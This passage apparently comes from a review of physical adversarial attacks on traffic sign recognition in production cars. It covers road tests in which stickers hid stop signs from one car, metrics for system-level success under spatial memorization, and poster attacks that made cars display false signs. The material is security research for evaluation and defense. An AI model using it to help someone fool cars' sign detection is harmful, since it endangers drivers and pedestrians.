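The researchers made each attack once with YOLOv5 and once with Faster R-CNN. YOLOv5 finds and labels objects in a single step, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then labels them. Using both designs raised the chance that one would resemble the unknown model in a car. With three attacks and five sign functions, the two models gave 30 combinations.

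The researchers ran the tests on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. They checked with a light meter that the brightness stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, and they placed the signs according to US traffic law. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the distance at which the car could detect an unaltered one. The car drove at 5 mph, the site's speed limit, so an approach took about 22 seconds. The researchers did three runs for every combination, which made 90 runs with an attack, and three for each function with an unaltered sign, which made 15 without.

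### When the display has to be right

The only result an outsider can see is the symbol on the car's display, which does not follow the camera's detections in real time. C2, C3 and C4 showed a new speed limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, no matter how early they had detected it. C2 showed the stop symbol once it had detected a stop sign and kept it on until the car passed the sign.

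This difference fits how road authorities place the two signs. Under FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US federal manual for road signs, a speed limit sign stands where the limit changes. The new limit does not apply before the sign, and a driver who saw a higher limit too early might speed up too soon. A stop sign stands on the near side of the intersection, as close to it as practical, so the driver has to respond before passing the sign.

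These cars don't display a speed limit sign until they reach it, so Wang and colleagues checked the display as the car passed the sign. If they had checked during the approach, as they did for stop signs, every speed limit attack would have seemed to succeed. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't show the correct sign, whether it showed a wrong symbol or none.

The rule for stop signs sets no deadline for the symbol to appear, so an attack counts as a failure even if the symbol lights up only two metres before the sign. That is reasonable at 5 mph, when a car can stop in under half a metre, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, even with hard braking. A test at road speed would need a deadline based on the braking distance.

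### Two successes in thirty combinations

Every car displayed the symbol in every run with an unaltered sign, so the attack very probably caused any missing symbol in the other runs.

| Car and sign | Unaltered sign shown | Attack combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
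| C4, 25 mph | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |

Eykholt's attack made with Faster R-CNN and Zhao's attack made with YOLOv5 both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Each attack failed when made with the other model, so neither model was better for both attacks. The other 28 combinations failed in all three runs, although three runs are too few to rule out occasional successes. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%.

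C2 still recognised the speed limit sign under all six versions of the attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's manufacturer may have needed different levels of accuracy for different signs, but they could not check this because the software is closed.

The 6.67% figure is an average over very different cases, not an attacker's chance of success. An attacker could first test several stickers on a rented car and keep only the ones that worked. Two of the six stickers would have worked reliably against C2's stop-sign function in these conditions, but such tests would have found none that worked against C3.

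#### Comparison with the published rates

In the original papers, the three attacks had an average transfer success rate of 51.6%, almost eight times as high.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. Eykholt's attack had the lowest rate but hid the stop sign from C2, while Jia's had the highest and worked on none of the cars.

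The published average is a share of video frames, whereas the 6.67% average is a share of drives. The gap between them therefore reflects both the move from research models to unknown production models and the move from single frames to the final display.

The published rates are also hard to compare with each other. The 18.9% is 47 of the 249 outdoor video frames that Eykholt and colleagues ran through a single detector. By default, that detector reported a sign only when its confidence was at least 80%, which made the sign easier to hide. The 46.1% is an average of outdoor results that ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the models. The 89.8% is an average of four detectors' rates, which ranged from 71% to 98%.

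Jia and colleagues had also tried their attack on a production car, an unnamed 2021 model that could read only speed limits. After the car passed an altered "40" sign, its screen did not show the limit. Wang and colleagues take their failures with this attack as evidence that the earlier success does not carry over to other cars. They add that previous tests on production cars had tried each attack only once. However, their tests differed from the earlier one in the car, the sign and the copy of the attack.

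None of the 18 combinations with a speed limit sign worked in these tests, although the researchers' university announced that stickers on "stop or speed limit signs" can confuse self-driving vehicles (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers judged the attacks by the symbol on a display and did not test whether a car driving itself would have stopped.

### A sign remembered for a minute

The timing of the speed limit display gave a first hint that the cars store signs. When a car is halfway past a sign, its forward-facing camera can no longer see it, so the system must have kept the result for at least a moment. An ordinary tracker could do that. To find out how long the cars kept a sign, Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment:

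1. They parked the car and showed it a sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds without moving the car.
3. They drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display.

If the car had kept a stop sign in memory, its symbol would stay on until the car passed the place where the sign had been. If it had kept a speed limit, the limit would appear when the car reached that place. The researchers tested each combination of viewing time and waiting time three times, for a total of 18 trials per sign function.

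C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in every trial, and C2 did so for both kinds of sign. C1 never kept it, even when the sign had been in view for 3 seconds and hidden for only 20.

Trackers typically drop an object within three seconds, but this system kept the sign in memory for 60. A tracker with a longer time limit would not explain the result, because the display changed when the car passed the sign's former position, whether the wait had been 20, 40 or 60 seconds. The system must therefore have stored the sign's position as well as its type. Wang and colleagues describe this spatial memorization as independent of time, though they tested waits of only up to 60 seconds.

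Hiding the sign by hand is equivalent to a perfect hiding attack that starts one second late. In the trials with one second of viewing and 60 seconds of waiting, the sign was invisible more than 98% of the time, yet C2, C3 and C4 still displayed it correctly. These cars would not have displayed it under the majority rule that Eykholt and colleagues had expected.

One second is also an upper limit on the time the cars need to memorize a sign, because the researchers didn't test shorter times. They later used this limit when they calculated scores.

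This memory makes the two successful attacks on C2 more impressive. If C2 can store a stop sign after a second or less, the stickers must have prevented that along the whole stretch of road where C2 normally detects the sign, in all three runs.

The result for C1 shows that the car forgets a stop sign within 20 seconds, but not whether it uses a tracker or keeps no memory at all. C1 also resisted all six attacks, so something other than lasting memory must have protected it.

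Spatial memorization could also spoil road test results, because a sign that the car stores in one run and does not pass could appear in the next. The road test in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* therefore followed the protocol that Wang and colleagues recommend. After each run, the experimenters moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear.

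### Rebuilt attacks, maps and anonymous cars

As in the simulated tests, Wang and colleagues did not have the original code. After consulting the original researchers, they rebuilt all three attacks from the papers, then checked each copy on the model its paper used, over the same distances.

| Attack | Original success rate | Rebuilt success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 63.5% | 60.5% |
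| Zhao and colleagues | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.7% |

By this measure, the copies were about as strong as the originals or stronger. But the check covers only the model each attack was made for, so a copy could match the original on that model and still transfer less well to a car.

The copy of Jia's attack failed on all four cars, but this is weak evidence against the original attack. In another experiment in the same study, the copy hid a printed stop sign from YOLOv5, the model it was made for, in only 47.5% of frames on average between 0 and 30 metres, and in just 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. Because it was so weak in that range, it would probably fail against any car with spatial memorization, even one that ran YOLOv5.

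Map data is another possible complication, because some cars combine the camera's reading with speed limits stored in a map. Such a car could show the right limit even if the sticker had fooled its camera. That is unlikely to explain the failed attacks here, because the researchers put up temporary signs on a car park roof, and a map would not contain those. In the memory experiment, the speed limit also appeared exactly where they had briefly shown the sign. On a public road, the map may well contain the real limit, so a car that uses both sources could be harder to fool there than on the roof.

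Wang and colleagues informed the companies whose cars they tested, and they reported the two working attacks to C2's manufacturer. They agreed with the companies to keep the models anonymous. Anonymity protects the manufacturer while it works on a fix, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same model or checking whether an update has fixed the problem. Owners of the five listed models cannot tell whether theirs is the vulnerable one.

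### How much of the market the cars represent

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Manufacturers sold about 15.6 million vehicles there that year, and at most 13.3 million of them had sign recognition. The five brands on the published list sold about 4.4 million vehicles, which is 33.2% of 13.3 million.

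The estimate does show that the cars came from major brands. Estimated the same way, one earlier test of a production car covered at most 3.8% of the market. Jia and colleagues did not name the car they tested, so the coverage of their test is unknown.

The estimate is not a reliable lower limit, however, because it includes all five listed brands, and the researchers tested only four of them. Without the untested brand, the share falls to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand that is. The estimate also counts every vehicle the brands sold, including any without sign recognition.

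Even a corrected share would describe the brands' sales, not the systems the researchers tested. They drove one model from each brand, and a manufacturer's other models can use different cameras, suppliers or software versions. Results for one sign may not even generalise to another sign with the same car. The two attack methods that hid a stop sign from C2 in every run never hid a speed limit sign from it, even with patterns made for that sign.

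## Calculating system-level success from per-frame results

Testing altered signs on production cars is slow. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to test each of 14 signs three times. They estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the lighting would change completely. They therefore proposed two surrogate measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which researchers can calculate from per-frame results. Both model a car with spatial memorization.

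### From distance bins to memorization windows

Besides the per-frame rates, the calculation needs three quantities:

- d, the distance from which the detector can find an unaltered sign
- v, the car's speed
- t, the shortest time the system needs to detect and memorize a sign

In the time t, the car covers the distance vt, which is the memorization window. The number of windows in the approach is:

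m = d / (vt)

At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), a car that needs one second has a window of 13.4 metres. A 30-metre approach contains 2.2 of these windows, so m is 2.2, which is allowed because m doesn't have to be a whole number.

If an attack's chance of success in window j is f_j and the windows are independent, its overall chance of success depends on the type of attack. A hiding attack has to succeed in every window, so its overall chance is the product of all the f_j. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every window, so its overall chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − f_j).

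Researchers usually measure rates for distance bins, not for windows. If the approach has n bins of equal length, each bin contains m/n windows. Wang and colleagues give all of these windows the bin's rate, so a bin with rate f_i contributes the factor f_i^(m/n). With both products running over the n bins, the measures are:

SysHA = ∏ f_i^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(m/n)

The exponent m/n is the length of a bin divided by the length of a window. For a 5-metre bin and a 13.4-metre window, it is 0.37.

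SysHA can also be written with the *geometric mean* of the bin rates, G, which is the nth root of their product:

SysHA = G^m

A geometric mean is very sensitive to small values. If an attack succeeds in every frame of five bins and in no frame of the sixth, its average per-frame rate is 83%, but G and SysHA are both zero.

Search theory has long used the same kind of formula. In its "glimpse model", a sensor gets one chance to detect a moving target in each fixed interval of time. The chance of missing the target over some distance is the chance of a single miss raised to the power of the number of intervals, which is distance / (speed × interval). *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (2026) applies this model to targets that cross a line of underwater sensors. It treats successive chances as independent, an approximation that keeps the calculation manageable,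 and notes that they may be correlated in practice.

### The gap between hiding and appearing

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same rate in every bin, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, provided that the approach contains at least one full window (m ≥ 1). The proof is short:

1. Let G be the geometric mean of the rates f_i, and H the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f_i. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the two ordinary averages add up to 1. So G + H ≤ 1.
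2. G and H lie between 0 and 1, so raising them to a power of 1 or more can't make them larger. So G^m + H^m ≤ 1.
3. SysHA is G^m and SysAA is 1 − H^m. Moving H^m to the other side gives SysHA ≤ SysAA.

Wang and colleagues prove the result differently, by adding up the probabilities of every combination of successful and failed bins. Their sum is exact only if there are as many windows as bins, but the result holds for any m of at least 1. It fails for smaller values. With a rate of 50% and half a window, SysHA would be 71% and SysAA 29%, but these scores are meaningless because the car would pass even an unaltered sign before memorizing it.

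The next table shows both scores for an attack with the same rate in every bin.

| Rate in every bin | SysHA, 2 windows | SysAA, 2 windows | SysHA, 5 windows | SysAA, 5 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

The gap is widest at a rate of 50%, where it is 50 percentage points for two windows and 94 for five. To score 90% over five windows, a hiding attack needs a rate of 98% in each bin, while an appearing attack needs only 37%.

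Wang and colleagues estimate that a per-frame success rate can differ from the system-level rate by nearly 50 percentage points. Their formula can give a slightly larger difference. With five windows and a per-frame rate of 67%, SysHA is 13.5%, which is 53.5 points lower.

### A worked example

To apply the measures, Wang and colleagues printed their rebuilt attacks and tested them outdoors on a stop sign, from 30 metres down to zero. The attack of Eykholt and colleagues, known as RP2, had these success rates against YOLOv2, the detector it was made for:

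| Distance | Per-frame success rate |
|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |
| Average | 56.8% |
| Geometric mean | 43.2% |

For a car at 30 miles per hour, the formula gives:

- With t = 1 second, m = 2.24 and SysHA = 0.432^2.24, or about 15%.
- With t = 0.5 seconds, m = 4.47 and SysHA = 0.432^4.47, or about 2%.

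Since the memory experiment showed that the cars need at most one second to memorize a sign, 15% is the highest score the formula gives at this speed. A faster car has fewer windows in which to memorize the sign, so the attack's success rate is higher. With t = 1 second, SysHA is 11% at 25 miles per hour and 20% at 35.

The bin with the lowest success rate affects SysHA the most. Suppose an attacker raises the success rate in the 15–20 metre bin from 65.4% to 100%. The average per-frame rate rises by 5.8 points, and SysHA rises from 15% to 18%. If the attacker instead adds the same 34.6 points to the 5–10 metre bin, the average rises by the same amount, but SysHA rises to 27%.

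Bins with a rate of 100% do not change the result, because they multiply it by 1. This is useful because a detector may miss distant signs even without an attack. In the earlier simulated tests, for instance, YOLOv2 never found a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Leaving the two farthest bins out of the example lowers the average per-frame rate from 56.8% to 35% but does not change SysHA.

#### The published score of 6.6%

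Wang and colleagues report a SysHA of 6.6% for this attack, averaged over 60 combinations of speed (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour) and memorization time (20 values from 0.05 to 1 second). For these combinations, the formula gives values from practically zero to 20%, with an average of 4.9%.

They give a window that covers several bins the ordinary average of those bins' rates, which is never lower than the geometric mean. This is probably why their average is higher. At about 34 miles per hour with t = 1 second, for example, the approach contains two windows of 15 metres. The bins in the far window average 88.4% and those in the near one 25.2%. Multiplying the two gives 22%, while the formula alone gives 19%.

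The choice of memorization times also affects the result. Five of the 20 times are a quarter of a second or less, and the formula gives scores below 0.2% for these. A car with a memorization time of 0.05 seconds would memorize a sign after a single frame from a 20-hertz camera. It would also memorize every momentary false detection, which a manufacturer is unlikely to accept. If real cars need longer, the published averages understate the success of hiding attacks and overstate the success of appearing attacks.

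### Published attacks with new scores

Wang and colleagues calculated SysHA for all three hiding attacks they had tried on production cars. The table gives the results against the detectors the attacks were designed for.

| Hiding attack | Detector | Weakest bin | Average per-frame rate | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (RP2) | YOLOv2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues (SIB) | YOLOv3 | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
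| Jia and colleagues (FTE) | YOLOv5 | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

They conclude that it may not be appropriate to call the earlier attacks effective at the system level, even when the attacker knows the detector. That is fair for two of the attacks, but the attack of Zhao and colleagues scored 45.1%. It would hide a stop sign on nearly half of approaches, which is a serious danger.

#### Transfer attacks

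The same three attacks averaged a per-frame success rate of 39.1% and a SysHA of 12.6% against six detectors they were not made for.

| Hiding attack | Average per-frame rate | Average SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the attacks have a higher SysHA against unfamiliar detectors than against the detector they were made for. For RP2, SysHA is 14.5% on unfamiliar detectors and 6.6% on the detector it was made for, even though its per-frame rate is lower on the unfamiliar ones.

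This is probably because the six detectors differ greatly. If all six had RP2's average rate in each bin, RP2's SysHA would be below 5%. It can average 14.5% only if the attack fools some detectors much more consistently than others. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular detector, and an attacker who faces an unknown car may have little chance of success or a very good one, depending on the detector it uses.

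#### Hiding and appearing attacks from the same paper

Zhao and colleagues had designed both kinds of attack, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two directly.

| Setting | Hiding, per frame | Appearing, per frame | SysHA | SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known detector | 87.1% | 29.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Six other detectors | 38.9% | 31.7% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

The hiding attack fools a known detector in three times as many frames as the appearing attack. But by the system-level scores, the appearing attack is almost twice as successful as the hiding attack against that detector, and about five times as successful against the others.

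#### An improvement that hardly matters

Spatial memorization also changes how much an improvement to an attack helps. Zhao and colleagues introduced a design that combines separate patterns for short and long distances, so that a false sign works over more of the approach. Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack and measured the attack with and without it.

| Distance | Without the design | With the design |
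|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 86.8% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 64.7% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 66.9% | 88.3% |
| 20–25 m | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| Average | 67.6% | 82.8% |
| SysAA | 98.2% | 100% |

The average per-frame rate rises by 15.2 points, a relative increase of 22%. SysAA rises by only 1.8 points, because the simpler version already fools the car on nearly every approach.

Even those 1.8 points come from averaging within windows. The simpler version succeeds in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, so the formula alone gives it a SysAA of 100%. That would overstate the attack's success if the car needs a full second to memorize a sign, because a car at 30 miles per hour crosses those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues average this bin with its neighbours, which brings the window's rate below 100%.

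SysAA also does not measure where on the approach the false sign first appears, which the design was meant to improve. A false stop sign that the car memorizes at 20 metres counts the same as one it memorizes at 5 metres.

### Fooling frames and fooling a window

Both measures treat the per-frame rate as the chance of fooling the system for a whole window. The two differ because a window contains several frames, and the chance of fooling the system for the whole window depends on how many of those frames it needs to memorize a sign.

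Suppose a car takes 20 frames a second and needs a quarter of a second to memorize a sign, so that each window has five frames. At 30 miles per hour, there are about nine such windows in 30 metres. If a hiding attack fools each frame with an independent chance of 80%, its success depends on the car's rule as follows:

| Detections the car needs within a window | Attack succeeds in one window | Attack succeeds in all nine |
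|---|---|---|
| All five frames | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| At least three frames | 94% | 58% |
| Any one frame | 33% | 0.004% |
| SysHA, which uses 80% for each window | 80% | 13% |

An attack with the same per-frame success rate can therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on the rule the system uses to combine detections. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows which rule a production car uses.

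The formula also divides the road into fixed windows, but a car could memorize a sign from frames on both sides of a boundary. If five detections in a row are enough anywhere in the 45 frames of the approach, the car's chance of memorizing the sign rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The effect is small here, but it always makes the hiding attack less likely to succeed and the appearing attack more likely to.

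The rule matters just as much for false signs. An appearing attack with an independent 20% chance of success in each frame has a SysAA of 87% over nine windows. But if the car needs five false detections in a row, the attack succeeds on only about 1% of approaches.

Real frames are not independent, which makes the formula more accurate in this respect. If an attack always succeeds or fails on all the frames in a window together, the per-frame rate equals the chance of fooling the window. That is a reasonable approximation for a quarter of a second, when a car at 30 miles per hour moves about 3 metres and the sign hardly changes in the picture. It is less reasonable for a full second, when the car covers 13 metres and the sign can double in size.

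The share of frames in which an attack succeeds can also be a poor predictor of system-level success when the system uses a tracker. In Piazzoni and colleagues' car-following simulation, detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%.

### Windows that succeed or fail together

SysHA and SysAA multiply the windows' chances, which is correct only if the windows are independent. Independence is hard to reconcile with the previous assumption, because if all the frames in a window tend to agree, the frames on either side of a boundary probably agree too, which makes neighbouring windows correlated.

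Without any assumption about correlation, the chance that a hiding attack succeeds in all windows still has a lower and an upper limit:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − f_j)) ≤ chance of success in all windows ≤ smallest f_j

The upper limit holds because an attack can't succeed in all windows more often than it succeeds in the window where it does worst. The lower limit holds because the chance of failing in at least one window is at most the sum of the chances of failing in each.

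If an attack must work in two windows to succeed, and it works in each on 50% of drives, its overall success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The rate is 50% if the attack works in both windows on half of all drives and in neither on the rest, 25% if the windows are independent, and 0% if the attack works in exactly one window on every drive.

An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one window, so its chance of success lies between the largest f_j and the sum of all the f_j, capped at 100%. If there are two windows and each f_j is 50%, the chance is between 50% and 100%.

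These limits show that part of the result holds even if the windows aren't independent. If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in each window, the hiding attack can't succeed on more drives than the appearing attack, because the smallest f_j is no larger than the largest. But the size of the gap does depend on independence. If each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in every window and otherwise fails in all of them, both attacks succeed on 50% of drives and there is no gap.

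#### Evidence from series of sign images

Ordinary recognition errors are strongly correlated across the frames of a single approach to a sign. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used 1,307 series of images from a German benchmark, each showing one sign as a car approaches it, and added realistic rain, haze, dirt and other defects.

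Groß and colleagues' network misread 7.9% of the images in series of ten. A majority vote over all ten images was still wrong in 3.7% of cases. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong in fewer than 0.1%. They attribute the difference to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during an approach, such as dirt on the lens, and so cause the same mistake repeatedly.

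They also tried to estimate how likely the vote was to be wrong. When they multiplied the error probabilities of the individual images, as if these were independent, the estimates were far too confident. By their measure, the overconfidence was about 30 times as high as when they took the smallest of the probabilities.

The data contain no attacks, but the same conditions affect altered signs. A sticker's print quality, the angle of the sun and the car's camera change little in the few seconds it takes a car to approach a sign.

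The object itself can also make misses in different frames dependent. *The missing link* treats missed detections as independent for typical cars, but warns that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames. This warning is relevant to altered signs, which are deliberately made unusual. In the paper's example of a stopped car ahead, the chance of a dangerous series of misses in uncrowded scenes is at most about 0.001% if misses are independent. If just one car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector always missed it, the chance would be at least 0.1%, nearly 90 times as high.

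#### How much correlation changes the scores

A simple example shows the effect of weather. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success in each window on sunny days and a 10% chance on cloudy days, with equally many of both. Its overall rate in every window is 50%. If the approach has five windows, which are independent on any given day, the results are:

| Attack | Sunny days | Cloudy days | All days | SysHA or SysAA from the overall rate |
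|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 59% | 0.001% | 30% | 3% |
| Appearing | Over 99.9% | 41% | 70% | 97% |

The gap between the two attacks shrinks from 94 points to 41. SysHA underestimates the hiding attack by a factor of almost ten, because it mixes days on which the attack works well with days on which it hardly works. Calculating the score separately for each kind of weather and then averaging would avoid this error.

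Correlation matters less when one window is much weaker than the others. The table below applies the limits to the three hiding attacks on known detectors, using two windows of 15 metres each (the distance a car at 34 miles per hour covers in the one second it needs). Each window's rate is the average of its three bins.

| Hiding attack | Far window | Near window | Lowest possible success | If independent | Highest possible success |
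|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 88.4% | 25.2% | 14% | 22% | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 99.7% | 74.4% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Jia and colleagues | 41.8% | 53.2% | 0% | 22% | 42% |

Zhao and colleagues' attack almost always succeeds in the far window, so its overall success rate depends on the near window, however success in the two windows is correlated. Jia and colleagues' attack is only moderately successful in both windows, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 42%, depending on the correlation.

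Researchers who film complete approaches don't need to assume independence. They can report the share of approaches in which the attack succeeded in every window, but they need many separate approaches under different conditions.

### Signs that the car memorizes too late

In the published scores, every window between 30 metres and the sign counts equally. A hiding attack therefore fails even if the car memorizes the sign only in the last few metres. That matches the rule for stop signs in the road test, but it doesn't suit a car that has to brake, which needs to memorize the sign early enough to stop.

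In the RP2 example, the attack is weakest in the last 15 metres, where a car at 30 miles per hour can no longer stop at the line. Counting only the stretch from 30 to 15 metres raises SysHA for the same attack and detector from 15% to 85% with a memorization time of one second, and from 2% to 73% with half a second.

The formula works for any stretch of road, so researchers can restrict it to the system-critical range. A low SysHA for the full approach is good evidence that the symbol will appear before the car passes the sign, but not that it will appear early enough for the driver or the car to react.

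### Signs that the car misreads

An attack can also make a system mistake one sign for another, such as a 25 mph speed limit sign for a 45 mph one. Neither SysHA nor SysAA covers this case, because the car detects a sign throughout and the outcome depends on which reading it keeps. Wang and colleagues left these attacks out of their study, but they discuss how the result would depend on the memory's design.

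If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work far from the sign. If later readings overwrite earlier ones, it has to work close to the sign. Groß and colleagues used another rule, in which the system chooses the reading that has occurred most often so far and settles ties in favour of the latest one. In the following examples, the real limit is 25 mph and the car reads the sign in three successive windows:

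| Readings, from far to near | Keeps the first | Keeps the latest | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 25, 25 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| 25, 25, 45 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| 45, 45, 25 | 45 | 25 | 45 |

The attack succeeds in one window out of three in both of the first two rows, but a different design fails in each. In the last row, the attack succeeds in two windows out of three but does not fool a car that keeps the latest reading.

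If the car keeps its first reading, the farthest window decides the outcome only when the car reads the sign in that window. Wang and colleagues state the rule without this condition. Suppose that in the far window, the car reads the wrong limit on 20% of drives, the right one on 30% and nothing on 50%. In the near window, it reads the wrong limit on 60% of drives and the right one on 40%. If the windows are independent, a car that keeps its first reading ends up with the wrong limit on 50% of drives. The far window accounts for 20%, and the near window adds 30%, which is 60% of the 50% of drives with no far reading. A car that keeps its latest reading ends up with the wrong limit on 60% of drives.

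Designers have good reason to favour later readings, because in the German series the error rate fell as the car approached and the sign grew larger in the picture. A car that favours later readings would correct many early mistakes, including those an attack causes at long range, but would be more vulnerable to an attack that works close up.

Stop signs are more complicated because a car with overwriting might show the correct and the wrong symbol in turn, or both at once, as it approaches the sign. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers would then have to define success from the driver's point of view. A driver who sees a stop symbol flicker on and off may well look up and notice the real sign.

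It is not known which of these rules production cars follow. Researchers could test this for speed limits with a variation of the memory experiment. They would show a parked car one speed limit sign, replace it with another in the same place, and then drive past to see which limit the car displays.

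## Making production cars show signs that are not there

If a car has spatial memorization, an appearing attack should succeed on a larger share of drives than of frames. The main road evidence comes from DiffSign, an attack from Ma and colleagues' *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two production cars displayed DiffSign's false signs on almost every drive in daylight. But one of those signs had fooled a detector in nearly every frame in similar light, so the result can't show how much the cars' memory helped.

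### DiffSign's results frame by frame

DiffSign uses an image generator to make posters that look like graffiti or advertising to people and like a traffic sign to a detector. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the poster showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual stop sign.

Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors at several angles, from 30 metres down to zero. These are the per-frame success rates against YOLOv5, the detector they had used to design the posters:

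| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall success rate was 83.3%. The false speed limit sign worked almost equally well in any light, but the false stop sign's success rate fell by nearly half at night, mostly because of failures at long range.

The posters also worked against detectors they were not made for. In sunshine and from straight ahead, the stop-sign poster fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. The lowest rate was for YOLOv4, which reported a stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers the last 10 metres in about three quarters of a second. If that is long enough for spatial memorization to store the sign, the attack succeeds on every approach despite the low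 detection rate farther away.

Older attacks that make objects appear transferred much less well. In a digital comparison, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded in 98.6% of images against its target detector and in at most 20.4% against each of seven others.

### Two cars on a sunny afternoon

For the road test, Ma and colleagues used two cars from leading brands. One doesn't recognise stop signs, so they mainly tested the false 5 km/h limit and added a false "children crossing" warning on one car. They placed the posters straight ahead of the car or to the side, drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between passes. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

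The paper doesn't report the number of scenarios or the result of each one. Each scenario had ten runs, which can only give a multiple of 10%, so the 97% success rate must combine several scenarios. It fits 29 successes in 30 runs, or 96.7%. Two signs in two positions would make 40 runs, but 39 successes would then be 97.5%, which normally rounds to 98%. The paper's conclusion describes the figure as "up to 97%", although no single scenario could produce it.

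This is strong evidence that a printed poster can fool a production car whose detector the attacker has never seen, but it only weakly supports the effect of memory. The false speed limit had fooled YOLOv5 in 97.7% of sunny frames and Faster R-CNN in 84%, so a car with an ordinary tracker would probably have displayed it on nearly every drive too. Testing the prediction requires a false sign that fools the detector in perhaps half of the frames, such as the stop-sign poster at night.

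### The stop sign at night

Ma and colleagues state that the night-time attack can reach 100% success at the system level because of spatial memorization. They infer this from per-frame results, and report no car tests of the stop-sign poster and no night-time road tests of any poster.

The inference is plausible for a car that runs YOLOv5 and stores signs. If the car takes a full second to memorize a sign and drives at 30 miles per hour, an average success rate of 47.8% gives a SysAA of at least 77%. The SysAA is higher if the successes are concentrated in one part of the approach, and the poster's weakness at long range suggests that they are.

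A real car may satisfy neither condition. Its detector could miss the poster throughout the approach, leaving no detection to store. The car may also lack a memory for signs, since only one of the two stop-sign functions that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign after it disappeared.

Even a car that stores the false sign may do so too late to act on it. In the simulator CARLA, Ma and colleagues ran ten drives towards each of four false stop signs. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for the other three, which included the one by Zhao and colleagues. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the distance at which the signs are recognised. In outdoor footage, YOLOv3 recognised DiffSign from 30 metres but the poster of Zhao and colleagues only from about 15. Wang and colleagues had calculated a SysAA of 87.6% for Zhao's appearing attack against a known detector. Their set-up was different,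 but the two results are compatible because SysAA also counts signs that the car stores too late to stop for.

### Altered speed limits in 2019 and 2020

Two earlier demonstrations made production cars misread real speed limit signs, so their results depend on which reading a car keeps as well as on whether it detects a sign.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, began with about 1,500 altered signs. They showed these on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres at various angles. They scored each sign by the share of views in which it fooled a stand-in classifier, excluding views in which the classifier misclassified the unaltered sign. About 100 signs scored above 90%, and they printed some of these for a test track.

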